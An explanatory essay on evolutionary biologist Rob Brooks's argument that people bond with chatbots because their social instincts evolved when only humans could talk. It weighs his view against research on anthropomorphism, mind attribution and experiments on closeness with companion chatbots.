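# Rob Brooks on theory of mind, anthropomorphism and why people bond with chatbots

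## Rob Brooks and the ideas behind his argument

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, argues that people treat machines that converse as people because human social instincts evolved when only humans could talk. "Anything we can talk to, we treat it like a human," he told Brooke Becher for *Love in the Age of AI* (2026). On this view, someone who befriends or falls for a chatbot is responding to it with the same social instincts people use with each other.

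Brooks is Scientia Professor of Evolution at UNSW, where he founded and directed the Evolution and Ecology Research Centre. On his UNSW profile, he describes himself as a biologist who studies the evolutionary consequences of sex, including how animals choose mates, the disadvantages of being attractive, and why bodies age. His group mostly studies guppies, field crickets and mice, with some projects on people. He became interested in chatbots fairly late in his career. He also writes for the public, and his first book, *Sex, Genes & Rock 'n' Roll* (2011), won a Queensland Literary Award for science writing. In 2013 he received a Eureka Prize for communicating science.

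His more recent papers, listed in UNSW's *Select Publications*, include a 2024 study with A. Prochazka of the jealousy people expect to feel over sophisticated sexual technologies, and a 2025 philosophy paper with R. L. Brown, "Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?" He also writes a newsletter, *Natural History of the Future*, with essays on monogamy and sexual jealousy and a regular "Artificial Intimacy News" bulletin. Judging by a UNSW page recruiting students to his chatbot research, he regards it as settled that people readily treat machines as if they were human. He considers it an open question whether machines can go on to build feelings like friendship and intimacy, and wants experiments to test this.

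### The book and its three kinds of technology

Brooks made the case at length in *Artificial Intimacy* (2021). In *Smaller brains?* (2024), an article on how AI might affect human evolution, he defines artificial intimacy as technologies that emulate human social behaviours such as making friends and forming intimate relationships. Other writers, including Becher, use the phrase for the resulting bond. The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle, who is much more hostile to talking machines than Brooks is, has published her own book called *Artificial Intimacy*, which Jeannette Cooperman discusses in an essay of the same name (2026).

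Brooks sorted the technologies into virtual friends, digital lovers and algorithmic matchmakers in an article that The Next Web republished as *Sex bots, virtual friends, VR lovers* (2021). Virtual friends include therapy apps, game characters and boyfriend or girlfriend chatbots, although in 2021 the most common by far were voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Digital lovers include sex robots, virtual-reality pornography, AI-enhanced sex toys and devices that transmit touch between distant partners. Sex robots get most of the attention, but Brooks thought they mostly distract from what matters. Algorithmic matchmakers, such as Tinder and Grindr, introduce people to one another.

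Brooks's categories overlap. His article places social media among the matchmakers, because the platforms suggest friends, but a few paragraphs later it refers to "social media (and other virtual friends)". UNSW's *Virtual sex and dollbots could lead to exploitation, academic warns* (2021), an announcement of the book, uses Facebook as the main example of a virtual friend. The overlap matters less because Brooks expected the boundaries to move. He thought social media might eventually turn into virtual friends that type and speak as human friends do, and he foresaw virtual friends gradually merging with digital lovers. The companion chatbot, a conversational program that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, is roughly that combination without a physical body.

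Brooks's categories share the idea that each technology engages a social capacity in its user that is far older than the technology. His favourite example is grooming. Monkeys and apes pick through each other's fur to build alliances, and humans do much the same by gossiping. Facebook makes gossip easy and keeps suggesting people the user may know, so users collect far more than the 150 or so friends they would normally have offline. Brooks notes that people spent about 192 minutes a day on gossip and other social "grooming" before smartphones, and that the average social media user now spends 153 minutes a day on the platforms. He concludes that the platforms displace offline friendship. The figures alone do not establish this, because some of those 153 minutes are presumably spent gossiping with the same friends online. But they do show that a machine can take up a very large share of the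 time people have for one another.

Brooks calls such capacities "human algorithms", using "algorithm" fairly literally to mean a series of steps that leads to a result. In a passage of the book quoted in Natalia Kucirkova's *Book Review: Artificial Intimacy* (2021), he describes friendship and love as "built through mundane, iterative interactions": paying attention, being generous, disclosing things about oneself. He borrows from the psychologists Elaine and Arthur Aron the theory that closeness consists in taking the other person into one's sense of self. If bonding is a procedure of this kind, then a machine that performs one partner's steps might set off the other partner's feelings, even if nothing else happens on the machine's side.

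In the announcement, Brooks warns that simulated relationships create opportunities for blackmail and manipulation, especially when companies control the data. But later that year, Brooks (2021) wrote in the Los Angeles Times, "On balance, though, I side with the machines and against the puritans."

Kucirkova, who had written a book on the future of the self, reviewed Brooks's book for the London School of Economics. She praised its history of how sexual practices change with technology but was unconvinced by its picture of intimacy. She thought Brooks's viewpoint as a biologist led him to emphasise instant gratification over the psychological ingredients of closeness, and that his comparisons with animals, such as bonobos that do not distinguish sex from play, risked reducing intimacy to physical pleasure. She wrote that people also want understanding, empathy and a sense of belonging, and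 that Brooks underestimated how long they would take to let such technologies into their intimate lives.

Kucirkova's objection about timing is weaker now than when she made it, a year before the release of ChatGPT. By March 2026 Becher could report that Replika, a chatbot companion app, had about 40 million users, about 500,000 of them paying. Neither number shows how many users stay or how attached they are. Kucirkova's other objection is more interesting because it weakens one part of the book and supports another. If people mostly want understanding and belonging, sex robots seem of minor importance, as Brooks partly concedes, and a program that listens and answers seems more likely to meet those wants. The ingredients in the passage she quotes are attention, generosity and disclosure, none of which is a physical pleasure.

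### Theory of mind, anthropomorphism and mind attribution

To say that people treat a chatbot "like a human" could mean several things, and psychologists have separate terms for them.

Theory of mind is people's ability to infer what others believe, want, feel and intend. A driver who sees a pedestrian glance at a bus and start running infers at once that the pedestrian wants to catch it. Nobody has direct access to another person's mind, so people could in principle doubt that other minds exist, as The Ethics Centre explains in an article on AI. But they have evolved to attribute mental states to others automatically.

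Anthropomorphism is treating something that is not human as if it had human traits. Mind attribution is judging that something has a mind, whether or not it has one. People may attribute agency, which is the ability to think and plan, or experience, which is the ability to feel. Theory of mind differs from both anthropomorphism and mind attribution because it is a capacity.

These often occur together, but one can occur without the others. A chess player facing a phone thinks "it wants my bishop" and moves the bishop. The player has usefully inferred a goal without supposing that the phone will be pleased to win. Someone who says "please" to Alexa may be following a habit of speech without inferring anything. Cooperman has named every car she ever drove, which is anthropomorphism but doesn't commit her to any belief about what cars feel. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included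 chatting with the company's language model LaMDA, went further and attributed a mind to it in the full sense, because he became convinced that it was sentient and so capable of experience.

Lemoine is an extreme case, but milder versions seem to be common. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, the researcher Madeline Reinecke cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT, meaning they thought there was something it is like to be ChatGPT. "Some degree" can cover anything from a faint suspicion to a firm belief, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of people agree with Lemoine. Reinecke also describes a survey in which reading real ChatGPT transcripts made participants more inclined to anthropomorphise the model, even though they knew a language model had produced the text.

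*Chatbots as social companions* (2023) found that people who perceived companion chatbots as more conscious and humanlike tended to hold more positive opinions of them and to report or expect greater benefits to their social health. This was true of both users and non-users, and it contradicts the common assumption that a machine that seems to have a mind must be disturbing. The finding is a correlation, so perceiving a mind may make a chatbot more appealing, or people who already find chatbots appealing may be more likely to perceive a mind in them.

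### Shapes, ELIZA and polite computer users

People responded socially to unlikely objects well before language models existed, and some of the older evidence is useful because the objects were so crude.

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short stop-motion film of shapes moving about a screen and asked them to write down what happened. According to Reinecke, only one participant described the scene in purely geometric terms. The others wrote about shapes that fought, chased one another and wanted to escape. The shapes had no faces or voices, so viewers inferred these goals from motion alone. The study doesn't show much more than that. A viewer can say that a triangle "wants" to get out just as someone retelling a cartoon might, and the task did not ask whether anybody thought the triangle was frightened.

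In 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a program that imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who echoes and restates what a patient says. The program did this by matching patterns and applying fixed rules. In an example from Weizenbaum quoted in Prospect, one rule turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH may mean. Users nevertheless felt heard and understood, and often anthropomorphised the program. The readiness to find understanding in a program's output has since been known as the Eliza effect.

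Weizenbaum explained the effect differently from how Brooks would. According to IEEE Spectrum, he came to blame modern life. He thought people in a world of science, technology and capitalism had grown used to seeing themselves as isolated cogs in an uncaring machine, and were so desperate for connection that they set aside their judgement and believed a program could care about their problems. Brooks sees the susceptibility as part of human nature. If Weizenbaum was right, people with full social lives should be fairly resistant to a talking program, whereas Brooks's account implies that they too will respond to it as if it were a person, even if they have less use for its company. They could both be partly right if people respond this way by instinct but welcome the experience more when they are lonely. Weizenbaum's observations of ELIZA's users can't settle the question, because he had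 no comparison group of people who were content with their social lives.

The communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues published a set of experiments in 1994 as "Computers Are Social Actors". In the best known, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that computer asked for them than when a different one did, much as people are more tactful to someone's face. Becher summarises the general finding as a reflex in which people apply human social rules to computers that give off social cues, even when they know the machine feels nothing.

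This is probably the most useful of the older results for Brooks's argument, because it shows that people can be polite to a computer without believing it has feelings to hurt. His argument can therefore hold even if most chatbot users know they are talking to software. However, the experiments found only slightly generous ratings, and they don't show that people form friendships with computers.

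### Brooks's own vocabulary

Brooks describes theory of mind without relying on the phrase, which does not appear in his 2021 article on the three kinds of technology, his 2024 article on human evolution, or the slides of his talk *Artificial Intimacy - the other AI*, subtitled "How Virtual Friends Engage Evolved Minds". In 2021 he wrote of "human algorithms". In 2024 he wrote that people have evolved no social capacity for dealing with computers, so they use their "tools" for dealing with other humans. He told Becher that the talking machine has "a free pass into that whole piece of human psychology".

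Brooks's looser wording covers more than the technical term does. Theory of mind is only one of the tools, along with grooming, gossip, attraction and self-disclosure. It isn't especially tied to affection, since people use it on rivals and swindlers as much as on friends. Brooks comes closest to discussing it in the 2024 article, where he notes that people dealing with other people monitor whether the other party is genuine, which means inferring hidden intentions. He then writes that a virtual friend has no feelings "but users treat them as if they do", which is a claim about anthropomorphism and leaves open what the users believe.

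## Why a talking machine seems to be a person

Brooks's explanation begins with grooming. Grooming is slow, and an ape can groom only one companion at a time, which limits how many alliances it can maintain. In *Grooming, Gossip, and the Evolution of Language* (1996), Robin Dunbar argued that talk replaced grooming as human groups grew, because a person can talk to several others at once. Brooks argues much the same in *My Friend the Chatbot* (2024), an essay for Quillette. He calls conversation "the substance of human relationships" and writes that the capacity to cooperate, make alliances and detect cheats evolved alongside language. As two people talk more, each forms a fuller picture of who the other is.

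In a 2024 talk, Brooks showed a slide that arranges a person's relationships in rings, with a partner or best friend at the centre, then about 5 people who give emotional support, a "sympathy group" of 15, and so on out to 150 friends and 500 acquaintances. People move toward the centre through conversation.

The rest of the argument is that, throughout human evolution, anything that talked was a person. People who heard speech could therefore assume that the speaker had a mind and aims, and almost always be right. A chatbot talks, so people make the same assumption about it and respond with the habits they use to build relationships.

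Some of this is Brooks's own wording and some is Becher's. She quotes him as saying that people anthropomorphise readily because "it's a survival instinct", and that anything able to speak to you is "probably a human with interests of its own". She is paraphrasing him, partly from his book, when she writes that our ancestors only ever heard language from other humans and that people therefore have no evolved scepticism about whether a speaker is authentic. Her version is also stronger than his. She writes that when a voice is present, we instinctively insist that there is a person, whereas Brooks says "probably". He is also speaking of things we can talk *to*, which excludes recorded station announcements, and nobody mistakes those for company.

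### Rustling grass and spoken words

Stewart Guthrie and Justin Barrett developed an older explanation for why people see minds where there are none, mainly to account for religious belief. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots. Someone who hears a rustle in the grass and wrongly assumes it is a lion wastes a little effort running away, but someone who wrongly assumes it is the wind may be killed. Evolution should therefore have favoured people who detect agents too often, a tendency psychologists call hyperactive agency detection.

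To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose missing an agent does 100 units of harm, a false alarm does 1, and a correct guess does none. If the probability of an agent is p, then assuming there is no agent does 100p units of harm on average, and assuming there is one does 1 − p. Assuming an agent is less harmful whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 1/101, or just under 1%. If one rustle in 50 is a lion, someone who ignores 50 rustles suffers 100 units of harm, while someone who runs from all of them suffers 49, despite being wrong 49 times.

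Assuming that a voice belongs to a person makes sense even without this imbalance. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 voices our ancestors heard came from a person (another invented figure, and probably too low). If both mistakes are equally harmful, it is better to assume a person whenever the probability is above one half, and 99.9% is well above that. Even if the imbalance is reversed, so that a false alarm is 100 times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99.0%, which speech still exceeds. Agency detection explains why people would accept very weak evidence of an agent, whereas Brooks's point is that speech used to be extremely strong evidence.

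Someone who suspects there is a lion in the grass can look again and see that the grass is empty, but someone who senses a person behind a chatbot's replies can only keep talking, and every fluent answer adds to the evidence that created the impression. If Brooks is right, the impression should grow stronger as chatbots improve, whereas if agency detection were the whole explanation, it should be strongest when people are unsure what they are dealing with.

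Reinecke and colleagues do think people are unsure about AI. They cite a virtual-reality experiment by Andersen and colleagues in which participants walked through a forest looking for other beings, though there were none. Participants reported more beings in mist than in clear air, but their expectations mattered more. Those told they had a 95% chance of meeting someone reported more beings than those told 5%. Reinecke and colleagues compare the public's current confusion about AI to the misty forest. I find the comparison more convincing for Blake Lemoine, who already assumed in his questions to LaMDA that it was sentient, than for an ordinary user of a companion app, who has no doubt that something answered and usually knows it was a chatbot.

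When Brooks calls anthropomorphism "a survival instinct", he is relying on agency detection. The phrase suggests that failing to notice an agent is dangerous, and he applies it to "things" in general, which would include cars and moving triangles as well as chatbots. But the reason he gives in his next sentence, that a speaker is probably human, is about how reliably speech indicates a human. The two ideas can be combined. Next Big Idea Club's *Why You Feel Bad for Your Roomba (and Talk to Your Cat)* presents anthropomorphism as a way of never missing a fellow human, with many false positives as a result. Brooks's case about chatbots would still hold if hyperactive agency detection turned out to be a myth, but he would need another explanation for why people name their cars.

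### Was every speaker human?

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, makes the most careful version of the speech argument. Macrine argues that fluent, responsive communication had always come from a living body that could be hurt or die, so people came to treat it as a sign of such a body. Macrine considers the obvious exceptions: masks, puppets and religious icons, and later writing and recorded voices. None of these could sustain a conversation in real time without a living speaker, since a person wears the mask and moves the puppet, and a recording cannot answer. People also heard voices in dreams and in the wind, but this does little to weaken Brooks's argument, because they tended to conclude that someone was there.

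Research on infants suggests that the back-and-forth of conversation matters more than the words. In one experiment that Reinecke and colleagues describe, babies of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which "replied" in varying beeps. When the box turned to one side, the babies looked the same way, as they do with people but not with inanimate objects. Across several such studies, conversation was a better cue to agency for infants than a familiar shape or the ability to move unaided.

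Reinecke and colleagues conclude that the link between communication and agency is "early-emerging, if not innate". The evidence that it emerges early is stronger than the evidence that it is innate. People have been talking to a one-year-old for a year, and the child could have learned from this that things which take turns in a conversation are alive. Brooks's account of today's adults would work almost as well if each had learned this rule in childhood. The distinction would matter for children who grow up with talking machines. If the rule is learned, they may never acquire it at full strength, whereas an evolved instinct should be much harder to lose.

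### What brief exposure does

The most direct evidence on chatbots comes from four experiments in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026). Farid Pazhoohi summarised them in *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). Participants rated how much agency and experience they thought chatbots such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude had. Some read short examples of a chatbot's responses and others chatted with one live. After even brief exposure, people tended to attribute more agency to the chatbot and, in some cases, more experience. Those who had used chatbots more and those who generally anthropomorphise more gave higher ratings overall.

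Pazhoohi reports the direction of these changes but no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers can't tell from his summary how large the changes were. The same three researchers had already released a preprint on the basic effect, *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023). *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which three sample prompts and replies were enough to raise ChatGPT's ratings for both agency and experience.

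It is less clear how much this helps Brooks. Someone who sees a chatbot write a decent joke for the first time has good reason to raise their estimate of what it can do. Higher agency ratings may therefore reflect ordinary learning about a product rather than a social instinct. Higher experience ratings are harder to explain this way, because a good joke is poor evidence that a program feels anything, but Pazhoohi found them only sometimes.

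Reading selected examples sometimes raised the ratings more than talking to the chatbot did. This is awkward for Brooks, because if being spoken to triggers the instinct, a live conversation should have the larger effect. Pazhoohi's explanation is that many participants used the live chatbot like a search engine and asked it factual questions, while the selected examples displayed humour and creativity. That is plausible, and it would mean that the experiments never really compared reading with *social* conversation. It would also mean that speech alone has a limited effect and that what the machine talks about matters too.

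A thesis by Jacobs, *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), bears on the disagreement between Brooks and Weizenbaum over whether loneliness makes people see a mind in a program. In eleven experiments between 2020 and 2024, Jacobs found that people attributed both agency and experience to many kinds of robots and AI systems. Loneliness predicted higher ratings for experience but not for agency, and the link with experience depended on how much people had used the systems before. These findings fit a compromise in which nearly everyone credits a talking machine with some ability to think, and lonely people are more likely to credit it with feelings too.

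### Suspicious listeners

People may have evolved to assume that a voice comes from a person, but they also evolved to be wary of what that person says. In a 2010 paper, Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which protect them from being misinformed. Listeners consider whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits with what they already know. Without such checks, people would gain so much from lying that listening would stop being worthwhile. This seems to contradict Becher's statement that people have no evolved scepticism about speakers.

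It doesn't contradict Brooks, who has himself written about detecting cheats. His best reply is that vigilance helps people judge whether a speaker is honest, but takes for granted that there is someone speaking. The target of a confidence trick may wonder whether the stranger is lying, but not whether the stranger exists. Even suspecting someone of bad motives assumes that they have motives. People had good reason to evolve defences against dishonest speakers, but no reason to evolve them against speech with nobody behind it.

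People keep some of their ordinary vigilance when they deal with chatbots. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a study in which participants made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation, and less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. But they also gave the advice more weight than their own first estimates, whereas people in older studies of advice usually favoured their own judgement.

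The evidence that Reinecke and colleagues collect leaves Brooks with a difficulty. People who anthropomorphise Alexa tend to trust it more, and after talking to a simulated language model, participants who saw it as more humanlike found it more trustworthy. If speech makes people assume a human with interests of its own, they ought to be somewhat wary, since those interests may conflict with theirs. Perhaps people assume a *friendly* human, because the machine is polite and asks for nothing. In that case the assumption depends on how the machine speaks, and "interests of its own" describes what our ancestors needed to notice better than what chatbot users feel.

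In his article on human evolution, which Live Science republished as *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, Brooks speculates that artificial intimacy might make people more cautious about interactions over phones and screens. People can already ask whether a caller is a machine, but they have to think of the question, whereas they automatically hear a voice as a person's.

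### Knowing that it is a machine

The other objection is that most users say they know a chatbot is software. Surveys support this, at least for feelings. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about the mental capacities of ChatGPT. For thinking, they rated it below adults but above infants, animals and robots, while for experience they rated it below everything except robots. In research that the Sentience Institute summarises, people rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* cites a survey in which 10% believed ChatGPT was sentient. That is far below the 67% in Colombatto and Fleming's study, probably because people are much more willing to grant "some degree" of consciousness.

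Brooks can accept all of these figures because the surveys measure beliefs and his argument concerns a reflex. The reflex is an automatic social response, such as feeling rude for ending a chat abruptly, while a belief is what someone would say on reflection if asked whether the chatbot has a mind. People can have the reflex without the belief, as Clifford Nass's polite computer users did. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* likewise notes that people sometimes implicitly treat chatbots as having minds while explicitly denying it.

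The chess player who finds it useful to think that the phone "wants" a bishop takes a middle position. *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness* (Datteri, 2025) describes a view on which two people who attribute the same mental states to a robot will predict the same behaviour, even if only one of them thinks the states are real.

The distinction between reflex and belief could make Brooks's argument too easy to defend. If people who say that chatbots have minds count as evidence for it, and people who deny this are merely unaware of their reflexes, then no survey could count against it. Testing the argument requires measuring the reflex itself. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that indirect tests of how people perceive machines with bodies, such as asking them to predict what a robot will do, mostly fail to match what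 the same people say about its mind. That supports separating reflex from belief, but it doesn't show that speech produces the reflex. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine makes the right kind of prediction, which is that the social response should rise with how closely a system imitates a living speaker, whatever users believe about it. The paper is theoretical, however, and the prediction still needs to be tested by experiment.

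Telling people about chatbots has had mixed effects on their stated beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that videos presenting the models as companions changed the mental capacities people attributed to them, while videos presenting them as machines or tools did not. Stone likewise found no difference between news stories that described the models in human terms and those that used computational terms. Macrine would take such results as a sign that education cannot stop the response, and would change the design of chatbots instead. But the machine and tool videos may have had no effect because viewers already thought of chatbots as machines.

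Brooks, for example, reflexively treats a chatbot as a person even though he doesn't believe it is one. In 2021 he created a chatbot on Replika, named it Hope and decided it was female. In his Quillette essay he describes Hope as "long on caring", but a few sentences later says that she obviously has no thoughts or feelings. He explains that what matters to most people in a conversation is how a friend *appears* to think and feel. Yet he neglected Hope for years, and reports that he has never yearned to chat with her or any other bot he tested. He found her pleasant and understanding, but she never surprised him.

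## How a responsive chatbot becomes a friend or lover

A chatbot must do more than seem like a person to become a friend. People treat bus drivers and receptionists as people without befriending them, and Brooks's indifference to his own Replika companion, Hope, suggests the same is true of chatbots. In his own writing, whether people bond with a chatbot depends on what happens in the conversation, although he made it sound automatic when he told Becher that "we start developing feelings" for anything we can talk to. A chatbot that talks like a person can also pay attention, remember, and draw out increasingly private disclosures, as friends and lovers do.

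### Taking another person into the self

Brooks borrows Elaine and Arthur Aron's theory of self-expansion, which holds that the people we are close to become part of our sense of self. Someone whose sister wins a prize, for instance, may feel proud almost as if they had won it themselves.

Psychologists measure this with the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, seven pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. In each pair, one circle stands for the self and one for the other person. Respondents pick the pair that best describes the relationship.

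The Arons' question procedure, from *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997) by Aron, Melinat and colleagues, shows how quickly this kind of closeness can arise. In the first experiment, 50 pairs of students who did not know each other spent 45 minutes working through three sets of slips of paper, taking turns to read one aloud before both responded. Some pairs had small-talk questions, while the others had tasks that grew steadily more personal. Brooks's examples of these tasks begin with naming your ideal dinner guest and end with saying what you would most regret never having told someone if you died that evening.

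Afterwards, the students rated their closeness using the circles and two further questions. On the combined seven-point measure, the average was 4.06 after the personal tasks and 3.25 after small talk, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. In later experiments, closeness did not differ significantly according to whether partners agreed on important issues, expected to like each other or knew that closeness was the goal. The personal slips combined disclosure with other relationship-building tasks, so the result cannot be attributed to disclosure alone.

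Brooks wrote in The Next Web that the pairs who disclosed more stayed closer "for many weeks". Aron and colleagues were more cautious, saying they aimed to produce a temporary feeling of closeness rather than a relationship. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Fast-Tracking Intimacy*, more than a third of the pairs talked or spent time together afterwards, but the researchers doubted that the procedure produced loyalty, dependence or commitment. The couple who famously married had met in an earlier, longer version of the procedure.

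Brooks thought machines could use the same process without knowing the Arons' list, because they could search online conversations for the questions that work best. He also cited research showing that the more people disclose to an ordinary computer, the more they trust the information it gives them. They also like it better when it admits to a weakness, such as running slowly because its scripts need debugging.

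### What Hope did

Brooks tried Replika after the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang recommended it to him on a panel. His first sessions, which he described in the 2023 ThePrint article *I tried the Replika AI companion*, followed the theory fairly closely.

The chatbot, Hope, began by asking Brooks how his day had been, how he was feeling and what he wanted. It also helped calm his nerves before a conference talk. Its coherent follow-up questions and the avatar's facial expressions gave him "every reason to believe she's listening". He also had the impression that Hope was forming a sense of who he was, which he considers central to intimacy.

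Hope's memory then preserved that impression. Brooks wrote in Quillette that when he came back after several years, Hope's sense of him had not faded "one bit". Human friends can remember only so much of one another's backstories, and after a long silence they may feel too awkward to get back in touch, but neither problem arose with Hope.

Soon after the first sessions, Brooks began to think that Hope was flirting with him. He asked whether Hope had deeper romantic feelings, and the chatbot replied that he would need a subscription, at about $70 a year, to continue in that direction. He didn't buy one. For those who do, Brooks's account explains the move from friend to lover by the same mechanism as the friendship, with the same exchange continuing on more intimate subjects. Becher reports that around 60% of Replika's subscribers say they are in a romantic relationship with their companion.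 But people who want romance have the most reason to subscribe, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a friendly chat turns into love.

Brooks's own example stops just before what should be the most important step in the Arons' procedure, in which both partners disclose increasingly private things. He describes Hope showing great interest in him, but he reports telling the chatbot little more intimate than that he was nervous about a talk. If he never fully went through the process, his failure to bond is weak evidence against it.

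His own explanation is the lack of surprise. He finds "no thrill in guaranteed validation", and he misses disagreeing and discovering unexpected things in common. This is consistent with self-expansion, the idea that closeness means taking another person into the self, because a companion that mostly reflects its user offers very little to take in. His experience is harder to reconcile with the view that feeling understood is enough. He also wonders whether he wasn't lonely enough.

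Brooks thinks conversations with chatbots can be real even though they are one-sided. He argues that most human conversations are unequal too, and that fans who cry at a Taylor Swift concert have real feelings although she can barely respond to any of them. The comparison shows that one-sided exchanges can produce strong feelings, which is enough to explain a user's affection for a chatbot. But the fans are not Swift's friends, since a friendship normally involves two people who each affect the other.

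### An unpublished test of self-disclosure

Brooks, Megan Eng and Sylvia Harmon-Jones tested the disclosure step in an experiment that compared deep with minimal self-disclosure. Brooks presented the study in his 2024 talk, on a slide headed "Escalating Self-Disclosure in Chatbots" that lists it as in preparation. No published version seems to have appeared since.

The researchers looked at how much information participants gave and received, the depth of self-disclosure, and closeness, measured with the overlapping circles. They found several positive and statistically significant links, but the direct effect was not significant. In such analyses, that pattern usually means that a treatment worked through intermediate steps, if it worked at all. That would fit Brooks's view that people build intimacy through repeated exchange. However, the slide doesn't give a sample size or describe what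 participants did, and its heading could refer to disclosure by the user, the chatbot or both. Without a full paper, it would be unwise to infer a particular chain of causes.

### Warm replies and deep questions

A published study separates two things that Hope combined, a caring manner and personal questions. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) first had 163 people in Italy chat by text for eight minutes on any topic they liked. Some used a chatbot instructed to be warm and empathetic, some a factual one that avoided emotional language, and others the default version. Participants felt closer to the warm chatbot than to either alternative, and found it more empathetic and humanlike. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* that the default version did about as well as the factual one.

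These results support the second half of Brooks's account and qualify the first. All three chatbots talked, so if speech were enough to start a bond, the gap in how close people felt to the warm chatbot and the factual one should have been much smaller. Speech may well be what makes people respond socially, but how close they feel depends heavily on how the chatbot treats them.

The second experiment, with 158 participants, kept the warm and factual styles and added either small talk or deep questions adapted from the Arons' procedure. Deep questions led participants to disclose more. Those who disclosed more felt more understood, validated and cared for by the chatbot, and those who perceived more of this responsiveness felt closer to it. The depth of the questions affected closeness only indirectly, in this way, and warmth had a larger influence.

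That sequence is close to what Brooks describes, with the addition that disclosure helps by giving the chatbot something to respond to. Someone who mentions a bereavement and gets a sympathetic reply feels cared for in a way that a conversation about the weather could hardly match. The sequence is less certain than the effect of warmth, though, because Telari and colleagues randomly assigned the questions and the style but only measured disclosure and responsiveness. People who were already enjoying the chat may have both disclosed more and judged the replies more kindly.

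### Does the user have to see a mind?

Perceived responsiveness includes feeling cared for, and it seems odd for people to feel cared for by something they believe cannot care. One view is therefore that people bond with a chatbot only if they attribute a mind to it, or at least some capacity to feel. The other view is that suitable replies are enough. Brooks is closer to the second view, as he was satisfied with Hope's merely apparent empathy.

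Telari and colleagues emphasise responsiveness, but their first experiment can't rule out mind attribution as a cause of closeness. According to Dolan, participants also credited the warm chatbot with a greater capacity for emotion. Warmth may have separately made people feel close to the chatbot and see a mind in it, or they may have felt close because they saw a mind. To find out which, researchers need to keep the replies the same and change what people believe about their source.

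*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), by Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, reports two randomised studies with 492 students in Germany. For about 15 minutes, participants answered questions in writing and, after each one, read a partner's answer to it. They thought the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand. Some came from real students and the rest from PaLM 2, a Google language model that the researchers had asked to invent six students and answer as them.

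In the first study, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. Their average closeness, on a nine-point version of the circles, was as follows:

| Type of question | Answers written by AI | Answers written by humans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personal | 4.48 | 3.85 |
| Small talk | 3.82 | 4.33 |

The AI's advantage on personal questions was statistically significant, but the human advantage in small talk was not. The researchers used software that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life, and found more self-disclosure in the AI's personal answers. They suggest that people hold back because a stranger might respond badly or misuse what they say, a risk that a language model doesn't face. But the study used only six AI-written and six human-written sets of personal answers, so the difference could partly reflect which students happened to take part.

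Kleinert and colleagues also found that participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more, but participants' own disclosure was not significantly related to how close they felt. This supports Brooks's emphasis on disclosure but suggests that the chatbot's disclosures matter as well as the user's. A computer's messages about its faulty scripts may have been a very modest example of such disclosure.

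The finding fits poorly with Telari's, in which the user's own disclosure was the first step towards closeness. This may be because Telari's chatbot could reply to what people told it, whereas a participant in the German studies who described a painful memory received somebody else's prepared memory in return. The lack of real replies could also explain why personal questions produced no more closeness than small talk overall, unlike in the Arons' classroom, where partners could respond to one another. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) describes a person or chatbot responding to participants' answers, which makes the exchange sound much more like a conversation than it was.

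The second study used only personal questions and included 334 people, some of them from the first study. Participants were told that their partner was either human or an AI. Average closeness was 4.17 among those told it was human and 3.72 among those told it was an AI, a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Those told it was an AI also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198. Their closeness still rose by about 1 point during the exchange, compared with about 1.2 points for the other group.

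Believing that the partner was human helped people feel close, but they could begin to feel close without that belief. This is roughly what Brooks should expect if the social response is a reflex that knowledge can weaken but not eliminate. The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is too strong, because the AI's advantage did not differ significantly between the two labels.

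Other experiments found no effect of the label. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a supportive or less supportive partner whom they believed to be either a chatbot or a human. People's feelings afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, but not on whether they thought it was human. Sharing good news may be an easy case for chatbots, since people hardly need a deep relationship with someone to enjoy their congratulations.

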